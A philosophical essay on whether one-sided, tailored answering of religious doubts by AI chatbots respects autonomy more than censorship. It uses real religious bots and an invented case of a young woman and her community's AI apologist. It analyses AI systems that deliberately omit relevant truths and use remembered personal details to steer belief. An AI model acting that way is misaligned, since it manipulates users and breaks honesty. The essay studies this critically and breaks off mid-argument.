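# Does one-sided, tailored answering of doubts respect autonomy more than censorship?

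## The two practices and the case used to compare them

Communities, governments and companies often want people to keep a belief, for instance that a religion is true or that a ruling party deserves its power. When material raises doubts about the belief, they can try to keep it away from people, which is censorship, or they can let people see it and answer the doubts with reasons that favour the belief. Religious traditions call the second practice apologetics, and believers have practised it for many centuries, in books and in conversations with friends. Answering seems more respectful than censorship because it gives people reasons and lets them decide. But an AI chatbot can answer each doubter separately, at any hour, with the reasons most likely to persuade that person, and it isn't obvious that someone answered this way is freer than someone who finds a page blocked.

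In 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagined a pastor who gets a plan from an AI system that combines both practices. The pastor first asks the system how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. It replies that their faith will grow stronger over time if they deliberately use AI to defend it, and will disappear if they don't. The pastor asks for advice and gets a detailed plan with content filters, monitoring systems and lessons that inoculate young people against doubt. In psychology, inoculation means exposing people to a weakened or already refuted objection so that they resist the full one later. Some of the congregation follow the plan, and they still hold the same faith long after AI has transformed the world.

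Shlegeris isn't confident that things will go this way, and grants the pastor that parents in this imagined future would have good reason to shield their children from the outside world. AI systems there compile dossiers on ordinary people and work out how to manipulate each of them. Shlegeris also expects that many devout people, if a very capable AI told them their faith was unfounded, would drop that AI and perhaps find one that disagrees, though it's an open question whether honest rival chatbots could still reach them. The scenario is hard to judge because the plan combines filters, which keep material from people, with lessons, which give people reasons. Someone who recoils from the plan may object only to the filters, or may have noticed something wrong with the lessons too.

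### Chatbots that already defend a faith

Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot released in 2023, offers anyone with a phone a mild version of the pastor's plan. According to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*, its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, built it on existing Gemini and GPT models and more than 32,000 Catholic doctrines and teachings. He intended it as a research tool for converts, students, scholars and priests, but within three weeks users were asking it about their own moral and personal troubles. Sanders is now building a second system, Ephrem, due in 2027, which is meant to match Church teachings and saints to the user's question and suggest related prayers or habits.

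Catholic Answers, an organisation that publishes defences of Catholic teaching, runs a talking 3D character called Justin. Justin began as a priest, "Fr. Justin", and lost the title after complaints. *Just Justin for Now*, the organisation's notice about the change, calls the character an "AI apologist". According to Catholic Answers' *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin*, the organisation's human apologists tested the answers for "accuracy and orthodoxy". These are different standards, though a Catholic who thinks the Church is right will expect them to agree.

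The Redeemed Christian Church of God, founded in Nigeria in the 1950s and now followed worldwide, has a chatbot named Apostle Stephen. TechCabal reports that it greets visitors as the church's "Digital Missionary". In an article for The Conversation, republished by Asia Times (2026), Adam James Fenton of Coventry University describes asking it about congregations in Coventry. The bot first asked for his name, email address and phone number, and when he declined, it insisted that the details were essential. It wasn't defending doctrine, so the episode is weak evidence about apologetics, but it does show a missionary chatbot pressing for the kind of personal information needed to tailor later answers.

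People do bring doubts to these systems. The International Mission Board of the Southern Baptist Convention launched one, called FaithBot, in April 2025. *Over 600,000 people using SBC International Mission Board AI tool ‘FaithBot’* (Gryboski, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 people had used it in English within about a year. Don Barger, who directs the board's work on AI, told Gryboski that some users raised doubts they had carried for decades and would probably never have shared with a human, especially a foreigner with an obvious agenda. This is the maker's impression of its own product, but it's easy to believe that people feel safer confessing doubts to a machine.

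Far more people take religious questions to general chatbots. Relevant's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week* reports on an analysis OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, which counted more than 70 million religion-related requests to ChatGPT a week between September 2025 and September 2026. About 45% concerned Islam and 34% Christianity. Some 22 million a week were about religious texts, and 16 million were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, the category that presumably includes most doubts. OpenAI interprets the findings as showing that people use AI to understand their faith better and not to replace it, according to a quote in Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The figures don't measure how many of the people asking were wavering in their faith.

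### Terms

*Censorship* is preventing people from reaching material, or preventing others from supplying it, because of what it might lead readers to believe. Closing an archive for repairs keeps people from its papers as effectively as a ban does, but it isn't censorship because the closure isn't meant to control what they believe.

An *apologist* is a person or AI system that answers objections in order to defend a belief fixed in advance. The word comes from the Greek for a speech in one's own defence and is not a criticism. The worrying kind of apologist practises *one-sided answering*, which means answering doubts by choosing which true considerations to present and which to omit so that the belief survives. *Tailoring* means choosing the content, order or style of an answer based on what one knows about the individual listener.

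People who argue about "respecting autonomy" can mean different things by "autonomy". *Personal autonomy* is governing one's own life by one's own judgment. *Epistemic autonomy* is forming beliefs by weighing reasons and sources for oneself. It doesn't require working everything out alone. For example, a patient who relies on a doctor, and has some idea why doctors are worth relying on, is still weighing sources.

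A person can have one without the other. An adult might decide, after careful thought, to join a monastery that restricts what its members read. He exercises personal autonomy in making that choice, but it leaves him with less material to weigh. A prisoner with a superb library has plenty of material but little personal autonomy. So an influence can leave all of a person's choices formally open while interfering with the beliefs she uses to choose among them, and a comparison based only on what people may do would leave out that interference.

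### Four things that "one-sided" runs together

Calling an answer one-sided can mean that the speaker settled the conclusion beforehand, picked the facts to suit it, tailored the answer to the listener, or hid some of this. People tend to confuse these meanings, but the existing chatbots illustrate that they are separate.

Having a fixed conclusion doesn't by itself mean withholding information. FAIR, a volunteer group that answers criticisms of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, states openly that its mission is to create conditions in which faith can flourish, so nobody who reads that will expect it to conclude that the critics were right. Mormonr's *About Us*, from a site that explains Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, suggests that "more data and context" can sometimes clear obstructions to faith. Someone who believes that has a reason to disclose every awkward document.

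Selection determines which facts appear in an answer. It can happen long before anyone asks a question. When Magisterium AI launched, for example, Religion News Service reported that its makers limited its information to official Church documents. Citations let users check what such a system includes, but don't show them what was left out of its library.

Selection can also happen answer by answer. For KUER's *It’s no human bishop, but LDSBot is here to chat about faith* (2025), a reporter asked ChatGPT and LDSBot, which the independent B. H. Roberts Foundation built on an OpenAI model, why the Latter-day Saint church has so much money. LDSBot answered with the church's teaching on prudent finances, citing a 1995 talk by the church's president at the time, and added that church money goes to humanitarian work. ChatGPT listed several causes, including tithing, investments and for-profit companies,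 and put frugality fifth. LDSBot confirmed the same details when the reporter pressed, but a user who accepted its first answer would have learned only the flattering part. This was one question on one day, and ChatGPT's list was a selection too, since every answer leaves something out. The selection at issue here is choosing facts by whether they help the belief.

Tailoring isn't necessarily linked to either of these. Good maths teachers, for example, tailor their explanations to their students. MagisAI, an app that draws on the writings of the Jesuit philosopher Robert Spitzer, lets users say they are fifth graders and get an answer at that level, according to the National Catholic Register's *Father Spitzer’s New AI App Takes Apologetics to Another Level*. Its guardrails are meant to keep every answer in line with Church teaching, so the app tailors the difficulty of an answer but not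 its conclusion.

Creed, a Christian companion app, goes further. Its cofounder Adi Agrawal said in Christianity Today's *Think of It As a Best Friend and Youth Pastor* (2026) that the app remembers what users tell it and grows more personal with use, and that a coming version will mirror the way each user writes. Partner churches can set their own values topic by topic. On gay marriage and similar subjects, the app cites Scripture and sends the user to a pastor or parents. Agrawal describes this as close to value-neutral, although a teenager's pastor and parents are unlikely to represent the full range of opinion. Neither maker describes choosing which facts to show a particular doubter based on what would persuade them. That stronger form of tailoring is what makes the philosophical problem hard.

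Any of the other features can be concealed, and some can be concealed while the rest are disclosed. The B. H. Roberts Foundation tells users of LDSBot that the bot has a "faith-positive disposition" and was also programmed to be candid and factual. The slant is therefore public, but a user who has read the notice still doesn't know which facts a given answer left out. With a more personal system, she might also not know that it opened with a certain point because of something she let slip a month ago. The philosopher Hugh Breakey uses the term *rational manipulation* for sincere argument that deliberately withholds relevant true evidence from a listener who doesn't expect it to.

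### Answers that include the objection

One-sided answers often don't look one-sided, because a competent apologist states the objection before rebutting it. FAIR set up a test page for its own question-answering bot and asked volunteers to try it on the hardest material, including polygamy and the history of race and the priesthood. Volunteers were to mark answers down for factual errors, missing historical context and a dismissive or defensive tone, and to reward a "faithful perspective that builds testimony", testimony being the Latter-day Saint word for personal conviction.

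A bot that did well on those criteria would give long, courteous, well-documented answers that included the critics' points. An observer might rate its transcripts highly for balance. But the volunteers' form has no box for an answer that leaves the user, reasonably, less convinced than before.

An apologist and an impartial adviser differ in how they would respond to a good objection. The adviser would concede that it's good and that the belief now looks more doubtful. The apologist would look for another reply, or grant the point and explain why it matters less than it seems. When the objection is weak, the two may give the same answer word for word, so a listener can't reliably tell from one conversation which aim the speaker has. She would need to see many conversations, including some in which the better argument was against the belief.

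### Hannah's letters

This section compares the two practices using an invented case, to avoid arguing about any real church. Hannah is twenty, so appealing to a parent's authority over a child can't settle the question. She grew up in a small religious community. According to its official account, the founder bought a valley with his own money and gave the land freely to the first families. In the catalogue of an online archive, Hannah finds letters from one of those families. The catalogue entry mentions that the writers complain of paying rent, and that the founder kept the deeds in his own name.

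Discoveries like Hannah's do happen. In 2013 Jeremy Runnells, a Latter-day Saint who was losing his faith, posted an 84-page critique of the church's historical claims, now known as the CES Letter. Religion News Service describes it as decisive in some members' departure, and notes that more orthodox members call it inaccurate or one-sided. Hannah's letters could mislead too, because they come from one aggrieved family, and a person who adds context to them isn't necessarily distorting anything.

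Suppose also that the bank that lent part of the money insisted on a single name on the deeds, that the founder forgave the rent in years of bad harvest, and that he later sold one farm over the protests of the family who worked it.

Under **regime A**, Hannah clicks on the letters, and the community's filter shows her a notice that the elders have blocked the file. (A filter that returned an empty search page would also be censorship, but covert.) She has the catalogue entry and her suspicions, and nobody offers her an explanation.

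Under **regime B**, she can read every letter. She takes her doubts to the community's AI apologist, which answers each one with true reasons, selected and tailored to her. Earlier conversations revealed that her grandmother raised her on stories of the bad harvests, so the apologist starts with the forgiven rent. It then explains the bank's condition but doesn't mention the farm. It also has a good answer to anything else she asks about in the letters. Regime B always includes a fixed conclusion, selection and tailoring, but concealment can vary. The community may have told Hannah all, some or none of how the apologist works.

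Under **regime C**, Hannah reads the letters and talks to an adviser who gives her the best case on each side. The adviser mentions the bank, the forgiven rent and the farm, and explains how a thoughtful defender and a thoughtful critic would each interpret them. It may use terms she finds easy to follow, but it doesn't choose facts by which side they will push her toward. It also doesn't have to pretend that the sides are equally strong, since the best case for the official account might be poor or very good.

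Regime C is an ideal, and current general-purpose chatbots may fall short of it. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported on studies by a consortium of universities, which found that chatbots quietly favour certain religions over others when users ask about converting. For The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, testers sorted seven platforms by their answers to religious questions. Two broadly guided readers toward Christianity, three guided them away from it, and two took an "all sides" approach. The top performer was one that guided readers toward Christianity, so the benchmark itself favours one direction. Even so, the spread between platforms suggests that a chatbot without a church behind it is not automatically neutral.

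### What stays the same across the regimes

In all three regimes, the belief at stake is the official account of the founding, and the case leaves open whether that account is broadly true. Otherwise, readers could easily compare a ban that protects a falsehood with an apologist who defends the truth, and credit the apologist's method with an advantage that comes from the belief being true.

The case also assumes that everything the AI apologist tells Hannah is accurate, as is the notice on the blocked file. This assumption is generous to real systems. In *Should we use AI and LLMs for Christian Apologetics?* (2024), Luke Plant, a software developer who writes Christian apologetics himself, described a short test of a chatbot from the Apologist Project. When asked to quote an early papyrus of John's Gospel, the bot produced a Greek sentence that Plant couldn't find in any edition, and then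 listed words that aren't on the surviving fragment. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Gryboski reports that in March 2026 Bobby Gruenewald, the founder of the Bible app YouVersion, said the best of them still misquoted Scripture at least 15 percent of the time. False answers wrong the listener for a familiar reason. Assuming the answers are true leaves the harder question of whether selection and tailoring can wrong her on their own.

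The elders who block the letters and the elders who commission the apologist are also sincere. They believe the official account and think Hannah will be better off if she keeps believing it. The case therefore excludes leaders who privately know the account is false, and it fits the motives that the makers of the real chatbots describe. Spitzer, for example, wants to keep young people from losing their faith for lack of someone who could answer their questions about science. If the apologist is an AI, the people who must be sincere are those who set it up and decided what it should defend, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a language model can believe anything.

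## The argument that answering doubts treats people as reasoners

Most people who compare the blocked letters with the apologist's answers will feel that the apologist treats Hannah better. The elders who block the letters decide for her what she may think about, while the apologist gives her something to think about. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An influence respects a person's autonomy to the extent that it works through her own assessment of reasons.
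2. An answer to a doubt works through her own assessment of reasons.
3. A ban works by removing reasons before she can assess them.
4. So answering a person's doubts respects her autonomy more than banning the material that raised them.

The autonomy in question is mainly epistemic, but Hannah's personal autonomy is also at stake, because her beliefs about the founder will affect whether she stays. Premise 3 has the best support, from a long line of philosophers and lawyers who defended free speech. But they were thinking about governments and banned books, and said much less about how well an apologist treats people.

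### Why blocking the letters wrongs Hannah

A state that bans a book to keep citizens from hearing its arguments seems to insult them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, it treats them like children when they are adults with a right to make up their own minds. Theories that start from this thought are called listener theories because they focus on the wrong done to the audience. The entry's example is a ban on Marx's *Capital*. Marx is dead, so the ban probably doesn't wrong him, and the people with the gravest complaint are living adults who might have read the book. Hannah is in a similar position, because the elders have kept her from reading the letters and the tenants who wrote them are presumably long dead.

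John Stuart Mill made the best-known case against suppressing opinions in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). His reasons concern knowledge more than insult. The people suppressing an opinion may be wrong about it, and even a mostly false opinion may contain some truth. When an opinion is entirely false, arguing with it still helps people understand why. If the official account of the founding is true, censorship leaves Hannah believing it without learning how well it stands up to a tenant's complaint. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Mill thought only that open discussion does better than an arbiter who declares what is true and suppresses the rest, so he didn't need to assume that the truth always wins.

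In his 1972 paper *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked what powers citizens could grant a state while still seeing themselves as autonomous, rational agents. For Scanlon, an autonomous person regards herself as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing competing reasons for action. She knows she will make mistakes and will never have all the information she needs, but she still wouldn't let a government protect her from those mistakes by controlling what other people may tell her.

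From this Scanlon derived what he called the Millian principle, which Godfrey-Smith (2026) quotes and partly defends in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. Under the principle, two kinds of harm can't help justify a legal restriction on speech: people coming to hold false beliefs because of it, and people doing harmful things because it led them to think those things worth doing. If a man reads a pamphlet in favour of burning barns and then burns one, the state may punish the arson but can't use it as a reason to ban the pamphlet. Scanlon did allow the state to control the time and place of speech, for example when speakers block traffic. He also worded the principle so that it wouldn't protect someone who publishes a recipe for nerve gas, since a recipe supplies the means to do harm rather than an argument for doing it.

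The legal scholar David Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, found a similar rule in American free speech law and named it the persuasion principle, under which the government may not suppress speech on the grounds that it is likely to persuade people to do something harmful. According to the Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, Strauss thought that false statements of fact deceive people rather than persuade them, so a state can punish defamation. He also thought that a speaker who incites an immediate crime bypasses deliberation, and he accepted that sufficiently harmful consequences can override the principle. None of these exceptions applies to the elders' case. The letters are genuine, Hannah has all the time she wants to think about them, and the worst likely result is that a twenty-year-old leaves her community.

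The elders might reply that they aren't a government. The strength of this reply depends on why bans are wrong, and listener theorists disagree about that. Some think a ban shows disrespect for people's basic capacities, which elders can do as easily as a government can. Others, including Scanlon in 1972, think a ban violates the relationship a state should have with its citizens. It's less clear that a religious community owes its members the same relationship, since people can usually leave a church more easily than a country, and a church has some legitimate interest in what its members believe. Godfrey-Smith drops the restriction to states. In his lighter version of Scanlon's view, many kinds of speech deserve protection because making up one's own mind has a special status, and this applies to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws. He also points out that stopping people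 from hearing speech interferes with communication, just as stopping people from speaking does. The elders interfere in this way, because they leave the archive free to publish the letters but block them on Hannah's screen.

### Scanlon's second thoughts and Brison's challenge

Scanlon abandoned much of his theory within a decade, partly because the Millian principle seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising and was hard to reconcile with the ban on cigarette advertising on television. He also came to doubt that a society should accept unlimited harm for the sake of free speech just because the harm consists of bad beliefs and the actions that follow from them.

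In her 1998 article *The Autonomy Defense of Free Speech*, Susan Brison asked why people who defend free speech by appeal to autonomy think that autonomy rules out interference with speech but not interference elsewhere. Governments make people wear seat belts and stop unqualified people from performing surgery, and few liberals think this shows contempt for anyone's autonomy. Godfrey-Smith, who quotes Brison, considers this kind of argument the best one against his approach and doesn't claim to have refuted it. He accepts that autonomy in forming beliefs might have to be weighed against other goods, but his instinct is to resist doing this case by case, partly because he doesn't much trust the people who would do the weighing.

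Brison's challenge threatens the idea that a ban is wrong whatever its benefits, but premise 3 is a weaker claim about how a ban works. Suppose the letters would certainly reignite a feud, giving the elders an excellent excuse for the ban. They would still be removing reasons before Hannah could assess them, and she would still lose some autonomy even if the excuse justified it.

Scanlon's later objection is more troublesome because it concerns the meaning of "autonomy", and so affects premise 1. *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (Scanlon 2011) has a passage headed "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He complains chiefly that people understand the word in too many ways. Sometimes it means a capacity that free speech strengthens by putting people in a better position to make decisions, and sometimes a liberty that others shouldn't interfere with. In his own early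 work it meant that listeners are responsible for what they believe, so nobody may silence a speaker on the grounds that listeners will believe the wrong thing. He now thinks this was far too broad as a general rule. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he adds that he no longer finds the concept helpful, but still prefers theories based on autonomy to their main rivals, which are based on democracy.

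Scanlon kept the simpler idea that people have an important interest in making up their own minds about political questions. A government with the power to restrict speech because it might mislead them would clearly threaten that interest. A law against false advertising may not threaten it, and might even serve it. Whether a rule is acceptable depends on how it affects the interests of speakers, audiences and everyone else involved.

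Hannah's case looks different under each of these ideas. If respecting her autonomy means treating her as responsible for her own beliefs, the argument for the apologist succeeds easily. The elders who block the letters refuse to give her that responsibility, while the apologist offers its reasons and leaves the verdict to her. But respecting her autonomy might mean helping her to be, in Scanlon's words, "in a good position to decide what to think". Blocking the letters does badly by that standard too, but it's no longer obvious that the apologist does well, because an answer that leaves out the farm puts her in a worse position than the same answer with the farm included.

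### How much an answer leaves to her judgment

Premise 1 is very plausible. If a friend changes your mind by pointing out a fact you had missed, you don't feel that she has taken over your thinking. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, defines persuasion as offering reasons in order to change someone's mind about a moral matter, and even calls it an essential way of recognising another person's rational agency. Godfrey-Smith draws on earlier work with Ben Kerr, in which they count threats and physical obstruction as interference, but not a civil argument that someone is making a mistake. They see a gradient between the two, with hostile speech and economic pressure somewhere in the middle.

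One might object that arguments are also a kind of force, because people can't simply choose whether a reason moves them. Once Hannah has read that the founder kept the deeds in his own name, she can't decide to find it unimportant. But this force seems harmless when the reason moves her because it's a good one and would stop moving her if she found out it wasn't, since being moved in that way is what it means to be reasonable. Premise 1 survives the objection but becomes more demanding, because assessing a reason properly usually means comparing it with others.

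Premise 2 is only partly true of the apologist by the standard in Scanlon's 1972 paper. The autonomous person in that paper weighs *competing* reasons. She may rely on other people's judgment, but only if she has her own reasons for thinking it likely to be correct and weighs it against evidence on the other side. Hannah can weigh the forgiven rent against the tenants' complaints, which she has in front of her, but not against the founder's sale of the farm, because she doesn't know about it. So the answer works through her assessment of the reasons the apologist mentions, but avoids her assessment of the reason it leaves out.

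That doesn't mean the apologist violates Scanlon's principle. Scanlon specified that he was limiting the authority of governments to control people's sources of information. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, he calls it "a long step" from there to a right that is violated whenever someone lacks the information she needs for an informed decision. A defender of the apologist can fairly cite this passage, but it also weakens the defense. If the principle only limits restrictions on speech, an apologist that restricts nobody's speech satisfies it however badly it informs people, so satisfying it is no evidence of respect.

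Mill is more of a problem for the apologist, and in the same chapter that supports premise 3. He wrote that someone has to hear her opponents' arguments from people who believe them and will defend them in earnest, not just from her own teachers, who choose how to state them and attach refutations. He also thought that open conflict between parts of the truth does less harm than "the quiet suppression of half of it". Hannah gets some of what Mill wanted because she reads the tenants' own words, and she would get less from an apologist that only summarised the letters. But the tenants can't respond when the apologist explains why the bank insisted on a single name. A living critic could ask whether the founder transferred the deeds after he repaid the loan, and would probably bring up the farm. Mill expected a dispute to benefit mostly calm bystanders who listen to both sides, but in the dispute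 Hannah is listening to, only one side can still reply.

Strauss's explanation of why bans are wrong raises a similar difficulty. He compared suppressing persuasive speech to lying because both interfere with a person's control over her own reasoning. If blocking the letters is wrong for that reason, elders who have the apologist leave out the farm need to explain why they aren't also interfering with Hannah's reasoning. They could reply that a speaker doesn't wrong her listener every time she keeps an answer short. But the apologist didn't leave out the farm to be brief, and Breakey would probably call its answer rational manipulation if Hannah didn't expect the omission.

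What the answerer knows also seems to matter. In *Sophisms and contempt for autonomy*, Stevens (2024) argues that argument has a special connection to respect for autonomy, which lets it produce moral goods of its own. Sophisms, which are deliberately deceptive arguments, spoil those goods, while paralogisms, which are honest mistakes in reasoning, do not. Omissions can also be honest or deliberate, although the apologist's answer isn't a sophism in the usual sense, since everything in it is true and each step may be reasonable. An apologist that had never heard of the farm might give Hannah the same answer, which would be incomplete but honest. The apologist in her case knows about the farm and doesn't tell her because the information might weaken her belief.

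### When giving reasons is paternalistic

The philosopher George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be disrespectful, which could apply even to an apologist who left nothing out. Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with people for their own good, and philosophers have often assumed that rational persuasion can't be paternalistic. Tsai thinks it can be when the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the relevant reasons, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to work out.

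Suppose Hannah's aunt hears about the letters and calls to explain about the bank before Hannah has finished the first page. Everything the aunt says is true, and Hannah might have been glad to hear it an hour later. But the aunt is calling because she doesn't expect Hannah to reach a sensible conclusion alone. Hannah can tell, and she has lost the chance to try. If something is wrong with this call, then an influence isn't respectful just because it works through reasons, and premise 1 needs a qualification.

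The apologist fits parts of Tsai's description. The clearest sign of distrust is that it leaves out the farm. Since the elders believe the official account, they must think Hannah would give the farm more weight than it deserves, which is a low opinion of her judgment. It's harder to say whether the apologist conveys that opinion, because a courteous chatbot that never mentions the farm gives no sign that anyone doubts her. Tsai's conditions, taken strictly, would then make the polite apologist less objectionable than the tactless aunt. That seems odd, because hiding a low opinion of someone doesn't improve it. Perhaps it's enough that Hannah would feel insulted if she found out how the apologist chose its answers.

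Tsai gives a reason to think less of some answers, but not yet a reason to prefer filtering or silence. The elders who block the letters show at least as much distrust of Hannah as people who give such answers, since they don't think she can handle the letters even with help. Refusing to argue with someone because you think she wouldn't follow the argument also shows distrust.

Critics have replied to Tsai in two different ways. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with him that giving reasons can be objectionably paternalistic, but disagrees about why. Tsai argues that such persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, while the paper argues that it is wrong because it goes against her will. On the paper's view, the aunt's call is wrong because Hannah didn't want it, regardless of how it affects the value of working things out for herself.

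In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. If so, the case can't show that ideal rational persuasion is disrespectful. Bondy adds that any paternalism in rational persuasion is epistemic, meaning that the persuader interferes with someone's inquiry to improve that person's beliefs. The elders' motives are probably mixed, since they care about Hannah's life as well as her beliefs.

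Bondy's reply creates a dilemma for the argument that answering respects autonomy, even though it seems to support that argument. "Rational persuasion" could just mean offering true reasons and drawing fair conclusions from them. The apologist does that, but so does the aunt, and her call seems disrespectful. If the phrase instead means an ideal that excludes the aunt, rational persuasion may well always be respectful, but a defender of the argument has to show that the apologist meets that ideal, and leaving out the farm makes that difficult. The defender has to apply the same definition to both the apologist and the aunt.

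Tailoring also raises a worry about respect. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, assumes that people hold their political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to evidence. A persuader can ignore those reasons, address them openly, or address them implicitly, and Marshall argues that even ignoring them is insensitive. Religious beliefs are probably similar in many cases. Hannah's attachment to the founder comes partly from her grandmother's stories, and the apologist uses this by opening with the forgiven rent, without mentioning her grandmother. A human friend might do the same out of tact, and the even-handed adviser could also offend her by treating the founding as a dry question about property records. So tailoring to someone's feelings can't be disrespectful in every case, but it's more suspicious here because the apologist uses Hannah's feelings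 to choose which fact she hears first.

### Whether it matters that Hannah asked

Unlike the aunt, who interrupted, the apologist answered doubts that Hannah brought to it. If persuasion is wrong when it goes against a person's will, as the 2017 reply argues, her request removes much of the objection. It may remove less on Tsai's explanation, because people can ask for things that spoil what they were trying to do, like a hiker who asks for a lift to the summit. Hannah might later wish she had thought about the letters longer before asking anyone.

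Even if consent is what counts, whether Hannah consented depends on what she asked for. Someone who asks a defence lawyer why the client is innocent knows what kind of answer to expect, and can't complain when the lawyer leaves out the case for the prosecution. If the community told Hannah that the apologist exists to defend the official account, her request was similar. People who have read FAIR's mission or LDSBot's notice are roughly in this position. But if she thought she was talking to the community's librarian, she was asking for whatever was relevant to the question, and she didn't get that. In either case, she had told the apologist about her grandmother in earlier conversations, perhaps while talking about something else. Asking about the deeds isn't obviously permission to use those stories to persuade her.

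### From "bans are disrespectful" to "answers are respectful"

If Mill, Scanlon and Strauss are right about bans, the elders who block the letters treat Hannah badly, but it doesn't follow that the elders who commission the apologist treat her well. That second claim needs its own evidence, and there is little of it in the free speech tradition. Premise 2 is persuasive mostly because it brings to mind a friend or teacher who answers a question honestly. That description fits the even-handed adviser in regime C better than it fits the apologist. Because the word "answer" covers both, it's easy to give the apologist credit that the adviser earned.

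A defender could concede all this and reply that the apologist might fall short of full respect and still be more respectful than the filter. There's a good argument for this. With the apologist, Hannah has everything she has under the filter, plus the letters and several true and relevant facts. Nobody tells her about the farm in either case. It's hard to see how adding true information could leave her less able to judge for herself. To resist this, a critic has to show one of two things that are possible but not obvious: that selected truths can leave a careful listener worse placed than silence would, or that the way someone influences her can wrong her even when she ends up better informed.

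Part of the original argument still holds. The filter shows Hannah only a notice, so she can dispute only the elders' right to block the file. The apologist has to make claims, which she can test by looking for the bank's records or showing the answer to a friend who knows more about the founder. She may also notice that the apologist's favourite point is weaker than it sounds. A founder who forgave the rent in bad years was charging it in good ones, but according to the official account he gave the land away freely. She would then have used the apologist's own material to reach a conclusion the elders didn't want. Giving her material she can use this way is a real form of respect for her as a reasoner, even if the elders didn't intend that use.

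The value of Hannah's freedom to answer back depends on how evenly matched she and the apologist are. The apologist never gets tired and knows which considerations move her, while Hannah is twenty and arguing about a place she loves. Her freedom to answer back is worth less here than it would be against an uncle at dinner. She also can't object that the apologist has ignored the farm until someone else tells her about it.

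## When true but selected answers count as manipulation

A critic may accept that the apologist leaves Hannah better informed than the filter would, but must still explain how the apologist wrongs her. The obvious charge is manipulation, which philosophers usually describe as influence that is neither force nor fair persuasion. That charge is hard to make here because people tend to associate manipulation with lying, flattery and guilt trips, and the apologist has told Hannah only relevant truths.

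Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that someone can manipulate another person by saying only things that are true and relevant. In his example, Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him wary of her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. Breakey thinks she has manipulated Bob, even though everything she says is accurate and he was happy to have the discussion.

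### Breakey's five conditions

On Breakey's definition, a persuader rationally manipulates a listener when all of these hold:

1. Persuasive aim: she wants him to accept a thesis.
2. Sincere thesis: she thinks the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. Misleading evidence: she knows of something true that she suspects he would take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. Deliberate suppression: she chooses not to mention it, because she worries that it could mislead him into rejecting the thesis.
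5. Innocent expectations: he has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The apologist has a persuasive aim even though Hannah believed the official account before she found the letters, because Breakey includes attempts to maintain or strengthen an existing belief. He excludes people who leave something out only to keep a discussion on track, so an apologist that left out the farm only to spare Hannah a digression on land law wouldn't be rationally manipulating her.

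The sincerity condition requires more than honest belief. The elders must also think that an informed, conscientious person who reasoned well from all the evidence would agree with them, and some believers don't think this. An elder might regard the founding as a matter of faith, and accept that a clever outsider with the whole archive could reasonably reject the official account. His apologist wouldn't then be rationally manipulating Hannah in Breakey's sense, but this doesn't excuse the elder, since Breakey accepts that an argument can fall outside his definition and still be morally wrong.

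The sale of the farm is a good example of misleading evidence in Breakey's sense, because it really happened and the elders expect Hannah to give it more weight than they think it deserves. But a persuader has to know about the sale to suppress it, and Breakey doesn't require persuaders to search their memories for awkward facts. If the elders kept the sale out of the apologist's library, the chatbot has nothing to suppress. The elders then meet the condition instead, because they suppressed the sale months before Hannah asked her question.

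Deliberate suppression includes mentioning the farm in small print, or in passing during another conversation, if the aim is to keep Hannah from noticing it. Emphasis doesn't count as suppression. Breakey says that leading with one's best points isn't rational manipulation, so on his definition the apologist may open with the forgiven rent because of Hannah's grandmother's stories. Tailoring makes manipulation easier, though it isn't manipulation in itself. Whether a fact is "misleading evidence" depends on what the particular listener would make of it. A pamphlet writer can only guess at that, while an apologist that remembers Hannah's conversations has a fair idea of which facts would trouble her.

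Her expectations are the part that the case leaves open. If nobody told Hannah how the apologist works, it meets all five conditions. Breakey describes four ways in which she might have come to expect omissions:

- Someone may have announced them, as courts do when they tell jurors that lawyers can't present certain evidence about a defendant's past misconduct.
- The speaker may have a job that consists of persuading people, like a politician or a salesperson.
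- The argument may be so openly hostile that nobody would expect help from the other side.
- The speaker may have well-known expertise and values. Nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories.

Breakey chose the word "compelling" deliberately. When expectations are murky or conflicting, he thinks rational manipulation is still possible.

### Why rational manipulation would wrong her

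Breakey gives three autonomy-based reasons why the practice is wrong. One is consent, which requires people who try to influence each other to do so by standards they both accept or would accept. Hannah presumably wants to judge the founding by everything she would consider relevant, and the apologist benefits from her belief that she is doing so. Persuaders usually present their case as thorough, because a case is more convincing when the person making it seems frank and well informed.

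Breakey says that rational manipulation therefore fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. This is clearly true of a single answer, since an apologist that added "I haven't mentioned one of the founder's land sales" would have revealed most of what it was hiding. It's less clearly true of a general policy of one-sided answering. Many people know that their newspaper supports a party and still find it persuasive, so an apologist that said openly that its answers were one-sided might pass the test and be nearly as effective.

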